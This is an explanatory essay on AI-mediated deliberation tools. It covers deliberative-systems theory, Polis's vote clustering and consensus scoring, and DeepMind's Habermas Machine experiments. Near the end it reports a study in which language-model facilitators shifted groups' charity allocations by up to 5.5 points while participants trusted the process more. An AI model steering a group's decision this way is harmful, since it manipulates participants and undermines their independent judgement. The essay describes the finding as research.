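# AI-mediated deliberation tools in deliberative systems: what they add, how they are taken up, and the risks of tight coupling and domination

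## What a deliberative system is and how it can fail

AI-mediated deliberation tools are computer systems that collect, sort, summarise or redraft what people say about a public question. On Polis, an open-source website, participants vote on one another's short statements and a program groups the voters by how they voted. AI mediators are language-model systems that use participants' views to draft a statement meant to win their shared support. Some governments use language models to condense the thousands of replies that a public consultation can bring in. These tools sit between citizens and officials, or between citizens and other citizens, and their worth depends a good deal on what happens on either side of them. For example, even an accurate summary changes nothing if no minister reads it. Political theorists call the larger arrangement a deliberative system, and they had described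 how it can fail before anyone used language models for this work.

The idea comes from theorists of deliberative democracy, who hold that laws and policies are legitimate when free and equal citizens can justify them to one another by argument, and that counting votes is not enough. For years these researchers mostly studied single forums: legislatures, constitutional courts, and minipublics, which are groups of lay citizens picked more or less at random to resemble the population. In "A systemic approach to deliberative democracy", an essay in the collection *Deliberative Systems* (2012), Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors argued that no single forum, however well designed, has enough deliberative capacity to legitimate most of a democracy's decisions, so one has to judge the whole system as well as its parts.

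### Why one forum is not enough

One reason to consider deliberation as a system, rather than one forum at a time, is scale. Millions of people cannot talk face to face, so every real forum works through some kind of representation, and each kind has its own weaknesses, as Dryzek (2017) points out in *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*. Another reason is that different forums tend to show different virtues of good argument. When Pedrini compared a Swiss parliamentary debate on immigration with an online discussion among citizens on the same issue, the legislators gave far more reasons for their positions, and the citizens showed more respect for positions they did not share. Landwehr and Holzinger found something similar in Germany on embryonic stem cell research. Members of the Bundestag mostly read out prepared statements and did not respond to each other, while citizens in a parallel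 forum did respond to each other.

Dryzek attributes this to the setting as much as to the people. A party expects its legislators to advocate, and advocates rarely admit to changing their minds. He compares this to a jury trial. Nobody expects the two lawyers to weigh their cases impartially, because the jury does that, in a room the lawyers may not enter. The trial depends on both justification in the courtroom and reflection in the jury room, and a fixed procedure links the two.

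### Functions and parts

Mansbridge and her co-authors define a system as "a set of distinguishable, differentiated, but to some degree interdependent parts". The parts divide the work, so that some do what others cannot do as well, and a change in one part changes some of the others. The system is deliberative if people in it deal with political conflict by talking, which covers arguing, demonstrating, expressing and persuading. They include in the system the state's binding decisions, the work that prepares them, informal talk about them, and talk about common concerns that nobody intends to turn into law.

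They give a deliberative system three functions. The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions based on good information and proper consideration of the relevant reasons. The ethical function is to promote mutual respect, which they consider part of deliberation itself, because deliberating with people means regarding them as sources of reasons and claims. The democratic function is to include the people a decision concerns, on equal terms. A single part of the system can serve one function while damaging another. In their example, fiercely partisan rhetoric violates some deliberative ideals but may still bring in people everyone had ignored.

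Most writers take their account of a deliberative system's parts from Dryzek, whose fullest list, written with Hayley Stevenson, has seven components. A proposal to close a local hospital illustrates them. Families discuss it at home, in the private sphere. Campaigners, newspapers and residents argue about it in public space, where opinion forms freely. The health ministry makes the binding decision in empowered space. Transmission carries views and reasons from public space to empowered space through petitions, parties, hearings and consultations. Accountability runs the other way, when the minister has to answer to the public for the decision. Meta-deliberation is argument about the system itself, such as whether the consultation was fair and how to run the next one. Decisiveness is the degree to which deliberation settles the outcome, rather than other political forces such as money or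 a bargain between parties.

Most of the tools are involved in transmission, which is harder than it sounds. A node is any forum, institution or tool through which communication passes on its way to other parts of the system. In *Politics in Translation*, Neblo and White (2018) name four conditions for one node to influence another. People at the receiving node must know of the other's activities (awareness), be able to understand what it produces (translatability), be willing to engage with it (receptivity), and have room to act on it (flexibility). A node that lacks receptivity becomes a choke point. Translatability involves a tension, because a simpler message travels more easily but may lose some of its specific meaning. A message that passes through several nodes can also become garbled, even if everyone along the way is honest. Neblo and White see redundancy as a partial remedy, because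 when several nodes do similar work, a view that misses one route may get through by another.

### Loose coupling and five faults

Coupling is how far a change in one part of the system forces a change in another. Mansbridge and her co-authors' ideal is loose coupling, in which each part considers reasons and proposals from other parts and then reaches its own decision. They list five ways real systems fall short of this ideal: tight coupling, decoupling, institutional domination, social domination and entrenched partisanship.

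A tightly coupled system loses its capacity to correct itself, because correction needs a second body that can look at a conclusion and reach a different one. If lawyers could follow the jurors into the jury room, the jurors would hear the same arguments as before, but their verdict would no longer be a separate judgement on those arguments, and a bad case pressed hard would face one barrier fewer. Mistakes also spread faster when each part has to move with its neighbours, so by the time someone objects, the error may have spread throughout the system. Agreement between forums also stops being informative. A minister has some reason to trust a view that three forums reached independently, but if they took it from one another, their agreement gives no more reason to trust it than one forum's view would.

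Decoupling is the opposite case, in which good reasons that arise in one part of the system never reach the others. The citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia and Ontario came close to this. Their designers excluded politicians to protect the discussion from party politics. When the assemblies' proposals went to referendums, the major parties found them awkward and disposed of them by not campaigning. Voters took little interest, and the reforms failed.

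Institutional domination means that one institution controls the other parts of the system, as when a ruling party runs the press, the courts and the assembly. Tight coupling can occur without any institution in control, for example when newsrooms all copy each other. Social domination means that one class or interest has undue influence across many parts at once, for example by owning newspapers and also financing parties. Under entrenched partisanship, people are so divided by ideology, religion or ethnicity that they will not listen to anything from the other side, even if every channel is open.

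### The Irish Constitutional Convention

In Ireland, the coupling may have been too tight. In late 2012 the Irish government set up a Constitutional Convention with a chairman, 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians, and gave it eight topics, including blasphemy, the voting age, the electoral system and same-sex marriage. Its members sat together as equals. The politicians were included partly to avoid the Canadian outcome, since a parliament is less likely to ignore a report that some of its own members helped to write. The design did well in this respect, as the government accepted the Convention's recommendation to hold a referendum on marriage equality, which voters passed in 2015.

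In a lecture at McGill University, Farrell (2017) called the Convention a "designed coupling" and asked whether the politicians might have contaminated the citizens' deliberation. The organisers had anticipated this risk. They mixed citizens and politicians at tables of about eight, changed the groupings between meetings, gave each table a trained facilitator, and had members vote by secret ballot so that no party could enforce a party line.

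Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, tested in several ways whether politicians dominated the citizens they sat with. Note-takers at the tables ticked off each contribution. Politicians held a third of the seats and made 356 of the 916 contributions (39 per cent), roughly a quarter more per seat than citizens. The count is rough, because a tick could stand for a murmur of agreement or a long speech, but members' impressions agree with it. In 403 survey responses from eight weekends, 14 per cent of those from citizens and 9 per cent of those from politicians said that some participants tended to dominate. A British experiment in 2015 had turned out worse. It compared an assembly of citizens alone with one that included politicians, and citizens in the mixed assembly were more inclined to feel that some members, mostly the politicians,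 dominated. That experiment lasted only two weekends, which may have been too short for the two groups to get used to each other.

So the politicians did not dominate the discussion, but what happened on electoral reform is more troubling. The politicians had a greater personal stake in this subject than in any other, and they arrived more hostile to change than the citizens. Over the weekend, a quarter of the members who had favoured a new electoral system turned against it, while 18 per cent of its opponents came to support it. Farrell and colleagues conclude that opinion moved to the position the politicians favoured most, which they treat as some evidence that politicians distorted the outcome. That evidence is weak, because their regression on the weekend surveys found no significant effect and the evidence of influence on other topics was inconclusive.

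Another possible explanation is that the politicians, who know a lot about electoral systems, had the better arguments. The data cannot separate this from undue influence. Because the coupling was so tight, with everyone in the same room, there was no separate body of citizens whose conclusion could be compared with the Convention's. Low domination of the discussion is weak evidence that a coupling is harmless. A better test is what happens to the outcome when the stronger party's interests are at stake.

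Some designs are looser. Ireland's next citizens' assembly, which ran from 2016 to 2018, had no politicians among its members, most likely because its agenda included abortion, which was politically toxic. Its recommendation to remove the constitutional ban on abortion still went to a referendum, which passed in May 2018. In Australia, the Public Accounts Committee of the New South Wales parliament sought wider public views for an energy inquiry in 2012, whereas most committees only take evidence from experts and affected groups. The committee's members were still legislators. Democratic Audit's *Coupling the relationships between different democratic institutions and practices* (2016) presents the inquiry as an innovative way of joining public and legislative deliberation, but one that depends on champions who can get elites to think differently, so a formal link between institutions is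 evidently not enough if nobody inside them wants to use it.

### A system without deliberating citizens

In *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, Owen and Smith describe a problem with judging a deliberative system as a whole. If a part may be undeliberative as long as the system works well overall, a system might pass the test with little or no deliberation among citizens. Their example comes from Robert Goodin, who spreads the deliberative virtues over a sequence of party caucus, parliamentary debate, election campaign and bargaining after the election. Politicians do all the deliberating in this sequence, while citizens just vote. Goodin half-jokingly called this "deliberative Schumpeterianism", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw democracy as a competition among leaders for votes.

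Owen and Smith think two things are lost when citizens do not deliberate together. First, citizens can no longer see themselves as equals who reason together towards a shared judgement, which Owen and Smith think is what makes deliberative rule acceptable. Second, people who argue with each other come up with reasons that none of them had at the start, and even a complete collection of existing opinions would lack these. They describe the difference as one between "we, together" and "we, all". This difference matters for any tool that takes in each participant's view separately and combines the results by computer.

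Another complaint is that a system's total respect or deliberative capacity can rise while a vulnerable minority gets less of it. Dryzek had argued that the rhetoric of the Australian populist Pauline Hanson, despite its racial stereotyping, made Australia more deliberative because it put neglected points of view in a form people could engage with. Owen and Smith object that this uses the targets of the rhetoric as means to a deliberative end.

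The defenders' reply, which Dryzek adopted from Dennis Thompson, is that not every practice in a deliberative democracy has to be deliberative, but each must at some point be justified deliberatively. Owen and Smith answer that such reflection is rare and typically comes with a constitutional crisis, as Dryzek himself admits, so it remains unclear how anyone is to justify more everyday undeliberative practices. They suggest a stricter rule, that every part of the system must meet a deliberative minimum unless severe inequality excuses it. Their objection seems right for talk radio or protest marches, since nobody ever decided to introduce either. But Thompson's requirement is practical for software, because an agency adopts a tool on a particular date, for a stated purpose and usually under a contract. The agency can be made to justify the tool to the people affected before it signs and again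 when it renews.

Other critics challenge the concept itself. Bevir and Chan (2023), in *What is a deliberative system?*, argue that theorists have never explained what such a system is, so nobody can say where one ends or how to evaluate what happens inside it. Dryzek likewise finds that the 2012 essay offers no effective way to assess the whole system. Mendonça, in *Deliberative ecologies*, would replace the language of systems, functions and pathologies with that of shifting webs of relations that have vulnerabilities. These are fair objections to scoring a whole country, but they are weaker against a narrower inquiry that takes one node and traces what goes in, what comes out, and who can do anything about it.

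### What to ask about a new tool

The theory suggests four questions about any tool proposed as a link between citizens and a decision. The first is which function the tool serves. Software that lets ten thousand people take part may greatly increase inclusion but do nothing for mutual respect, because people who never hear one another have little chance to show it.

Which parts of the system a tool connects depends on who supplies the text, who reads the result, and whether the reader has any duty to respond. A tool that only links citizens with each other may improve public space without changing transmission.

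If a tool's output misrepresents what people said, someone has to be in a position to notice before it can be corrected. That could be a participant, a journalist, an official with time to read the original statements, or a rival forum that reached its conclusion in a different way. A second forum that depends on the same tool is a weak check, because it is likely to repeat the mistake.

The last question is who can check a node. It matters even when the node's output is accurate, because whoever sets the rules has the power to change what passes through. Republican political theorists hold that people are dominated if someone has a power to interfere with them that they cannot check, even if that power is never used. On that view, an operator's good record is not enough. Participants need some way to inspect the rules, contest them, and get their views to the decision-maker through another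 channel.

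## How Polis turns votes into a map of opinion

Polis is the easiest of these tools to inspect, because its code is public and outside researchers have examined it closely. Work on it began in 2012, and the Computational Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, maintains it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. It sorts people by how they vote, without analyzing what they write.

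### Statements, votes and gaps

The organisation running a Polis exercise, called the convener, describes a topic and writes seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time, click agree, disagree or pass, and can leave whenever they like. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to one another.

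Small and colleagues left out replies partly to make it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic. Colin Megill, one of the founders, gave other reasons in an interview and a blog post quoted in *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026). He said that most people on social media read and never write, so asking for a click brings in more of them. He also said that without replies, every response fits into a table, which computers are good at analysing and people are not.

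Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most of the cells are blank. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations with 100 or more participants. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, with about 33 votes per participant, so about three-quarters of the cells were blank. Polis fills each blank with the average vote of those who voted on that statement. It generally drops participants with fewer than seven votes, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle of the map.

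### From votes to groups

With 128 statements, each participant's votes are a point in a space of 128 dimensions, too many to plot. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Polis plots everyone on these two axes, so people who voted alike tend to appear near each other. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the first axis captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the second 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent.

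Filling blanks with averages also makes people who voted on few statements look more moderate than they may be. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements is therefore placed twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues warn that this can overcorrect early on, because participants tend to see the most divisive statements first.

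Polis uses k-means clustering to find opinion groups on the map. The program places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To save computing, it first sorts participants into 100 small clusters and then groups those. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the others. A new number must score best four times in a row before the display changes.

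For each group, the report lists the statements that set it apart. Polis estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement as (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), which equals one half when there are no votes. It divides this by the same estimate for everyone outside the group to get the statement's representativeness. It then weights the result by a test of statistical significance so that a handful of votes cannot put a statement at the top. If a group has no statement that its members distinctively agree with, the report lists ones they distinctively reject.

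### Which statement comes next

Few people will vote on hundreds of statements, so it matters which ones they see. The chance that a statement comes up next is proportional to its priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here a is the estimated share of participants who agree and p the share who pass. E is the statement's extremity, meaning how far from the centre of the map a participant would be if they had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. N is the number of votes the statement has received so far. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in, which gives late additions a chance.

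The formula gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of an equally extreme one that everyone disagreed with, and after 30 votes, 961 times. A few early passes can also mean that a statement is rarely shown. The developers treat passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, although the Computational Democracy Project's documentation page *Comment Routing* mentions a debate over whether people also pass on expert opinions because the language is technical.

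Until January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same priority instead of using this formula, and a bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff could establish this because the code is open, but for those sixteen months conveners were running conversations under a different rule from the published one.

### Scoring agreement across groups

If Polis simply counted agreeing votes, the largest group could decide what passed for common ground. Group-informed consensus is a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. It takes the estimate of agreement for each group and multiplies the results:

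group-informed consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20, and all of them vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.20 |
| B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

The score for A is 73/82 × 5/22, and the score for B is 57/82 × 15/22. A has more supporters, but its score is less than half of B's because most of the small group did not agree with it. A's representativeness for the large group is about 3.9, so the report would probably list it as a view that distinguishes that group.

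The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the score is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority. It tends to favour a statement with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group over one that a couple of large groups want, and one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score down. This is a gain for inclusion, but only for minorities that the program recognises as a group. The program forms at most five groups, and a minority too small or scattered to form one gets no such protection, because its votes are only a fraction of a larger group's.

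Thirty of the hundred people did not agree with B, but its score of 0.47 does not show whether they disagreed or had no opinion, since a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. The score also falls as the number of groups increases. Support of 75 per cent in every group gives about 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. Missing votes also affect the score. If nobody in the small group had seen A, the estimated agreement for that group would be one half and A would score about 0.45, almost as much as B.

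The result depends most of all on where the program draws the groups. Suppose it had split the same hundred people into two groups of 50, each with 40 members of the old large group and 10 of the old small one, and that the members from each old group were divided for and against in the same proportions as before. A would then have 38 agreeing votes in each group and score 0.56, while B would have 35 in each and score 0.48. A would now beat B even though nobody had changed a vote. Such a split is possible because Polis forms groups from votes on all the statements, and the main division in a conversation may differ from the division on any one statement.

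### Unstable groups

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. This matters more because Polis does not always find the same groups in the same votes. It recalculates the map as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous result. This saves time but makes the final groups depend partly on the order in which people voted and moderators acted.

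Gelauff tested how much this matters by choosing the number of groups again from the final votes, with the same range of options. The new number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff does not argue that the new numbers are better, and could not recover the reported groups from the exported data, which contain only the final state.

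The program also never tests a single-group option, so even a public that agrees on nearly everything will normally be split into at least two groups. Polis reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. Journalists, facilitators and researchers routinely lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, and this evidence suggests they should not. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting has closed. They can also check whether statements of common ground still score well when the groups change.

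### Who writes, who votes and what moderators remove

Conveners influence the outcome before participants arrive. In Gelauff's sample, they wrote a median of 23 opening seeds, and in 61 per cent of conversations they added more after voting had begun. Opening seeds made up 17.6 per cent of the final list in the median conversation, but the earliest participants see little else, and nobody can vote on a concern missing from the seeds until someone raises it. Participants disagreed with seeds more often than with each other's statements (29.4 per cent of votes compared with 17 per cent), which is some evidence against the suspicion that conveners use seeds to manufacture agreement.

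Conveners also decide which submitted statements stay. Across 112 conversations, they rejected about 45 per cent of roughly 37,000 submitted statements, although a few very large conversations raised that figure and the typical conversation had a lower rate. Participants get no notice of the decision. Some removal is necessary because duplicates and nonsense waste everyone's time, but Small and colleagues concede that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

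There is some evidence that moderators deserve this trust. Gelauff looked at 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes from other people. They drew more passes than other statements in the same conversations, but not significantly more disagreement, so moderators seem to have rejected statements more for being unclear or irrelevant than for being unpopular. However, the test does not cover the cases that matter most. About half the conversations used strict moderation, under which nobody sees a statement until a moderator approves it, so the statements rejected there have no votes to examine.

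The map shows only people who heard about the conversation and cared enough to take part. A small opinion group may represent a large part of the population that nobody invited. A quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, which leaves many of them off the map.

Better recruitment solves part of this. *Polis 2.0* (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill) describes a conversation about AI with more than 1,000 Americans, who were recruited by quotas to resemble the population and cast an average of 77 votes each. Young adults were still under-represented. The organisers supplied about 150 seed statements and human moderators removed 300 statements, so the organisers still influenced which statements participants could vote on.

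### Whether the result is consensus

On Polis, 81.7 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Some of this may come from the priority formula, and Gelauff suggests using conversations from the period of the bug to find out how much. It is also easy to write something that few people would reject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* raises a related concern that any ranking by approval across groups may give politically moderate comments more visibility and leave other views unrepresented.

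Connor, a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, objects to calling the result consensus. In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people achieve consensus by discussing a question. Connor argues that Polis's developers treat it as a pattern that already exists beneath people's disagreements and that a computer only has to find. Political conflict then looks like noise in the data. Connor calls the output "illusions of consensus", detached from the people and disputes it came from.

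The evidence for this comes mostly from the developers' talks, interviews and papers, along with press coverage and data from past conversations. The developers did not respond to Connor's attempts to contact them. The evidence also includes an account from one user, Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. He stopped using Polis after a single trial, partly over data protection and partly because he could see no substantive connection between the statements it had linked as consensus. Connor found no other public complaint like his.

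Connor wrongly describes consensus statements as those with the most agreeing votes in each group, when the score multiplies support across groups. The objection still holds, because Polis identifies statements that people accept separately and has no step at which they work out whether those statements fit together or what they would give up for them. Owen and Smith would call this the view of "we, all" and not of "we, together". Participants can answer each other indirectly by looking at the map and writing new statements, but in Gelauff's sample only about 16 per cent wrote anything and about 8.5 per cent demonstrably came back for a second session. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* describes the results as usually going on to a dialogue among citizens, stakeholders or decision-makers. If that dialogue doesn't happen, the convener has a useful survey, but participants have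 done little deliberating.

### Language models in Polis

In 2023 the developers piloted Anthropic's model Claude to help facilitate, moderate and summarise conversations, work that people had been doing by hand. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) covers these pilots, and Connor examines one that used data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to make the area a better place to live. Claude sorted the residents' statements into topics and summarised them. The developers then gave it the summaries and asked for new statements that were likely to get consensus.

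Claude produced six statements. One included the line "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Connor compares them with the ten resident-written statements that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement, which were far more concrete. Residents wanted cheaper internet and better traffic flow on Scottsville Road, and they voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it. In these statements, residents mostly made local government or the city's utility company responsible for acting, whereas Claude often gave that responsibility to a general "we".

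No resident voted on Claude's statements, so nobody knows how they would have scored. The procedure also made vague statements likely, because the summary mentioned traffic and media but no particular streets or companies. Connor does not claim that the six statements are typical of what Claude writes, and a pilot with a 2023 model is weak evidence about current models. The residents' most popular statements were specific, and some accused people in power, which is evidence against the idea that Polis itself only produces platitudes.

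Polis 2.0 adds narrative reports that a language model writes while a conversation is running. Wright's slides for a university seminar show a beta example and list model-written moderation advice and help with drafting statements as features for later versions. Connor's remark that Polis does not currently use language models is therefore out of date for the reports, but still true of the method that produces the map and the groups.

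## How a language model drafts a statement that a group can share

Polis can find common ground only in statements that somebody has already written. An AI mediator drafts new statements that both camps might accept. The most prominent example is the Habermas Machine, a research system that Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe training and testing it with 5,734 people in Britain. It uses caucus mediation, in which each participant communicates only with the mediator, in private, as when a human mediator goes back and forth between two parties in separate rooms.

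### Opinions, drafts and critiques

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The machine uses these opinions to write several group statements meant to express the group's common ground. Participants rate and rank the statements, then each privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

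The machine contains two language models. One is a generative model with 70 billion parameters, based on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which writes 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly. The other is a reward model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla that reads what a participant wrote and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

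probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The machine uses the scores to predict how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, then combines these rankings in a simulated election. It repeats the procedure several times and shows participants only the winners, so they never see most of the candidates. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them.

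### The simulated election

Suppose Amina wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Carol is undecided but thinks schools should teach more politics. The generative model writes three candidates:

- X: lower the age to 16 for all elections.
- Y: teach politics in schools and try voting at 16 in local elections first.
- Z: teach politics in schools and keep the age at 18.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

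| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Z | Y | X |
| Carol | Y | X | Z |

Each candidate is one person's first choice, so a count of first choices would end in a tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. Ben and Carol rank Y above X, and Amina and Carol rank Y above Z, so Y beats each of them by two votes to one. A candidate that beats every other wins, so the group sees Y.

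Sometimes the pairwise results form a circle. Seven people might prefer X to Y by 5 to 2, Y to Z by 5 to 2, and Z to X by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 5, while the chain from Z to X has a strength of 4, so X wins. The method also handles near-copies, which a model writing 16 drafts is likely to produce. If first choices decided the election, three versions of Y could split Y's support and let another draft win.

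Tessler and colleagues call the election fair because every participant's predicted vote counts equally. But the majority still rules, so a statement that three people in a group of five rank first will win, however much the other two dislike it. Polis's group-informed consensus would give that statement a lower score, provided Polis recognised the two as an opinion group. In the Habermas Machine, any protection for a minority has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

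*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes the proportional veto core, a standard that would protect minorities in the vote itself. Under this standard, a fifth of the group can block a statement if the alternatives that everyone in that fifth prefers to it make up more than four-fifths of the total. The paper also considers whether 16 drafts are enough when a model could write an enormous number of statements, and it designs methods with guarantees that cover a much larger set.

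Writing more drafts may not help by itself. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the method on Gemma 2, a small off-the-shelf Google model, and varied the number of drafts from 1 to 50. A language model estimated how well each statement suited the participants. Its score, on which lower is better, was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50, with no clear trend in between. By this measure the election contributed nothing, but no human rated the results. When DeepMind's researchers removed parts of the original machine, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. They also found that their small reward model did better than a much larger general-purpose model that had no special training. The two results may differ because a simulated election depends on how accurately the model predicts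 people's votes.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, and people tend to rate longer statements higher. But participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length.

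A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like the writer's personal opinion. They found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, yet the paper's one-page summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

A lead of 56 to 44 over novices is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The human mediators also had no critique round, so nobody knows how well they would have revised their statements. Speed is a more convincing advantage, since the machine took seconds and the mediators several minutes.

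The evidence for the critique round is better. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they did so only because they had put work into the revision, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one of which had not received the critiques. People preferred the statements that used their critiques, so the machine was evidently making good use of them.

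### Whether groups moved closer together

The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members who agreed and disagreed with a position. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across the three cohorts, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

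Participants' own accounts also suggest a modest effect. They reported no change in their view after 60 per cent of discussions, and moving closer to the group's view after 30 per cent. Yet two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Perhaps many found it fuller or better written than a paragraph they had produced in five minutes.

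The researchers also tested whether reading other people's views was enough to bring groups together. They had 372 people in 75 groups rate each other's opinions without seeing any group statements, and their agreement did not change. The paper's summary says these people "directly exchanged views", which is an overstatement, because they could not reply to each other or ask questions. They also had no critique round, unlike the cohorts that used the machine. The experiment shows that reading a few paragraphs is not enough, but it does not show whether a conversation would have done as well as the machine.

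The effect may not depend on AI either. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may cause the convergence.

### How much minority views counted

An accurate mediator should write for the minority as well as the majority. To test this, the researchers used a program that converts text into a list of numbers, and drew a line between the numbers for a plain "no" to the question and those for a plain "yes". They then placed every opinion and every group statement on this line. A minority weight of 0 would put the group statement at the majority's position, and 1 would put it at the minority's.

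Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average, and they had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the machine took the objections into account. The critique round therefore gave minorities some protection that majority voting cannot provide.

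The measure is rough, however, because positions on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in participants' own ratings of the issue. The line also covers only one dimension, for or against, so a statement could sit at a fair midpoint and still leave out the minority's main reason. Giving minorities extra weight in the text did not stop opinion from drifting towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

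### Limits and later experiments

Each of these groups had at most five people discussing, all in the UK. A language model wrote 10,000 questions on British issues, and the researchers kept about 5,500, partly to avoid provoking offensive comments. The machine does not check facts, moderate or keep people on topic, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Participants had little reason to misrepresent their views because nothing depended on the outcome. Chinchilla is also now an old model. Newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

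The researchers also tried the machine on a more representative sample of the public. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose again. On some questions, views in separate groups shifted in the same direction. The researchers tested for bias in the statements and did not find that it explained these shifts.

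Later experiments have mostly changed the design instead of repeating it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, another DeepMind team (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let participants talk to each other. The study put 879 people into groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Each group had five minutes of typed discussion per round, and a language model facilitated most rounds. The facilitator did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having it. Their main reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

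The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. A live facilitator in a five-minute chat is quite different from the Habermas Machine, but much of the evidence for the Habermas Machine is participants' approval, and in this study approval did not rule out a model steering the result.

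A live facilitator can also help people share what they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested groups whose members each held different facts. Groups with a language model as facilitator brought up 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. This epistemic gain came from getting participants to tell each other what they knew, which caucus mediation rules out.

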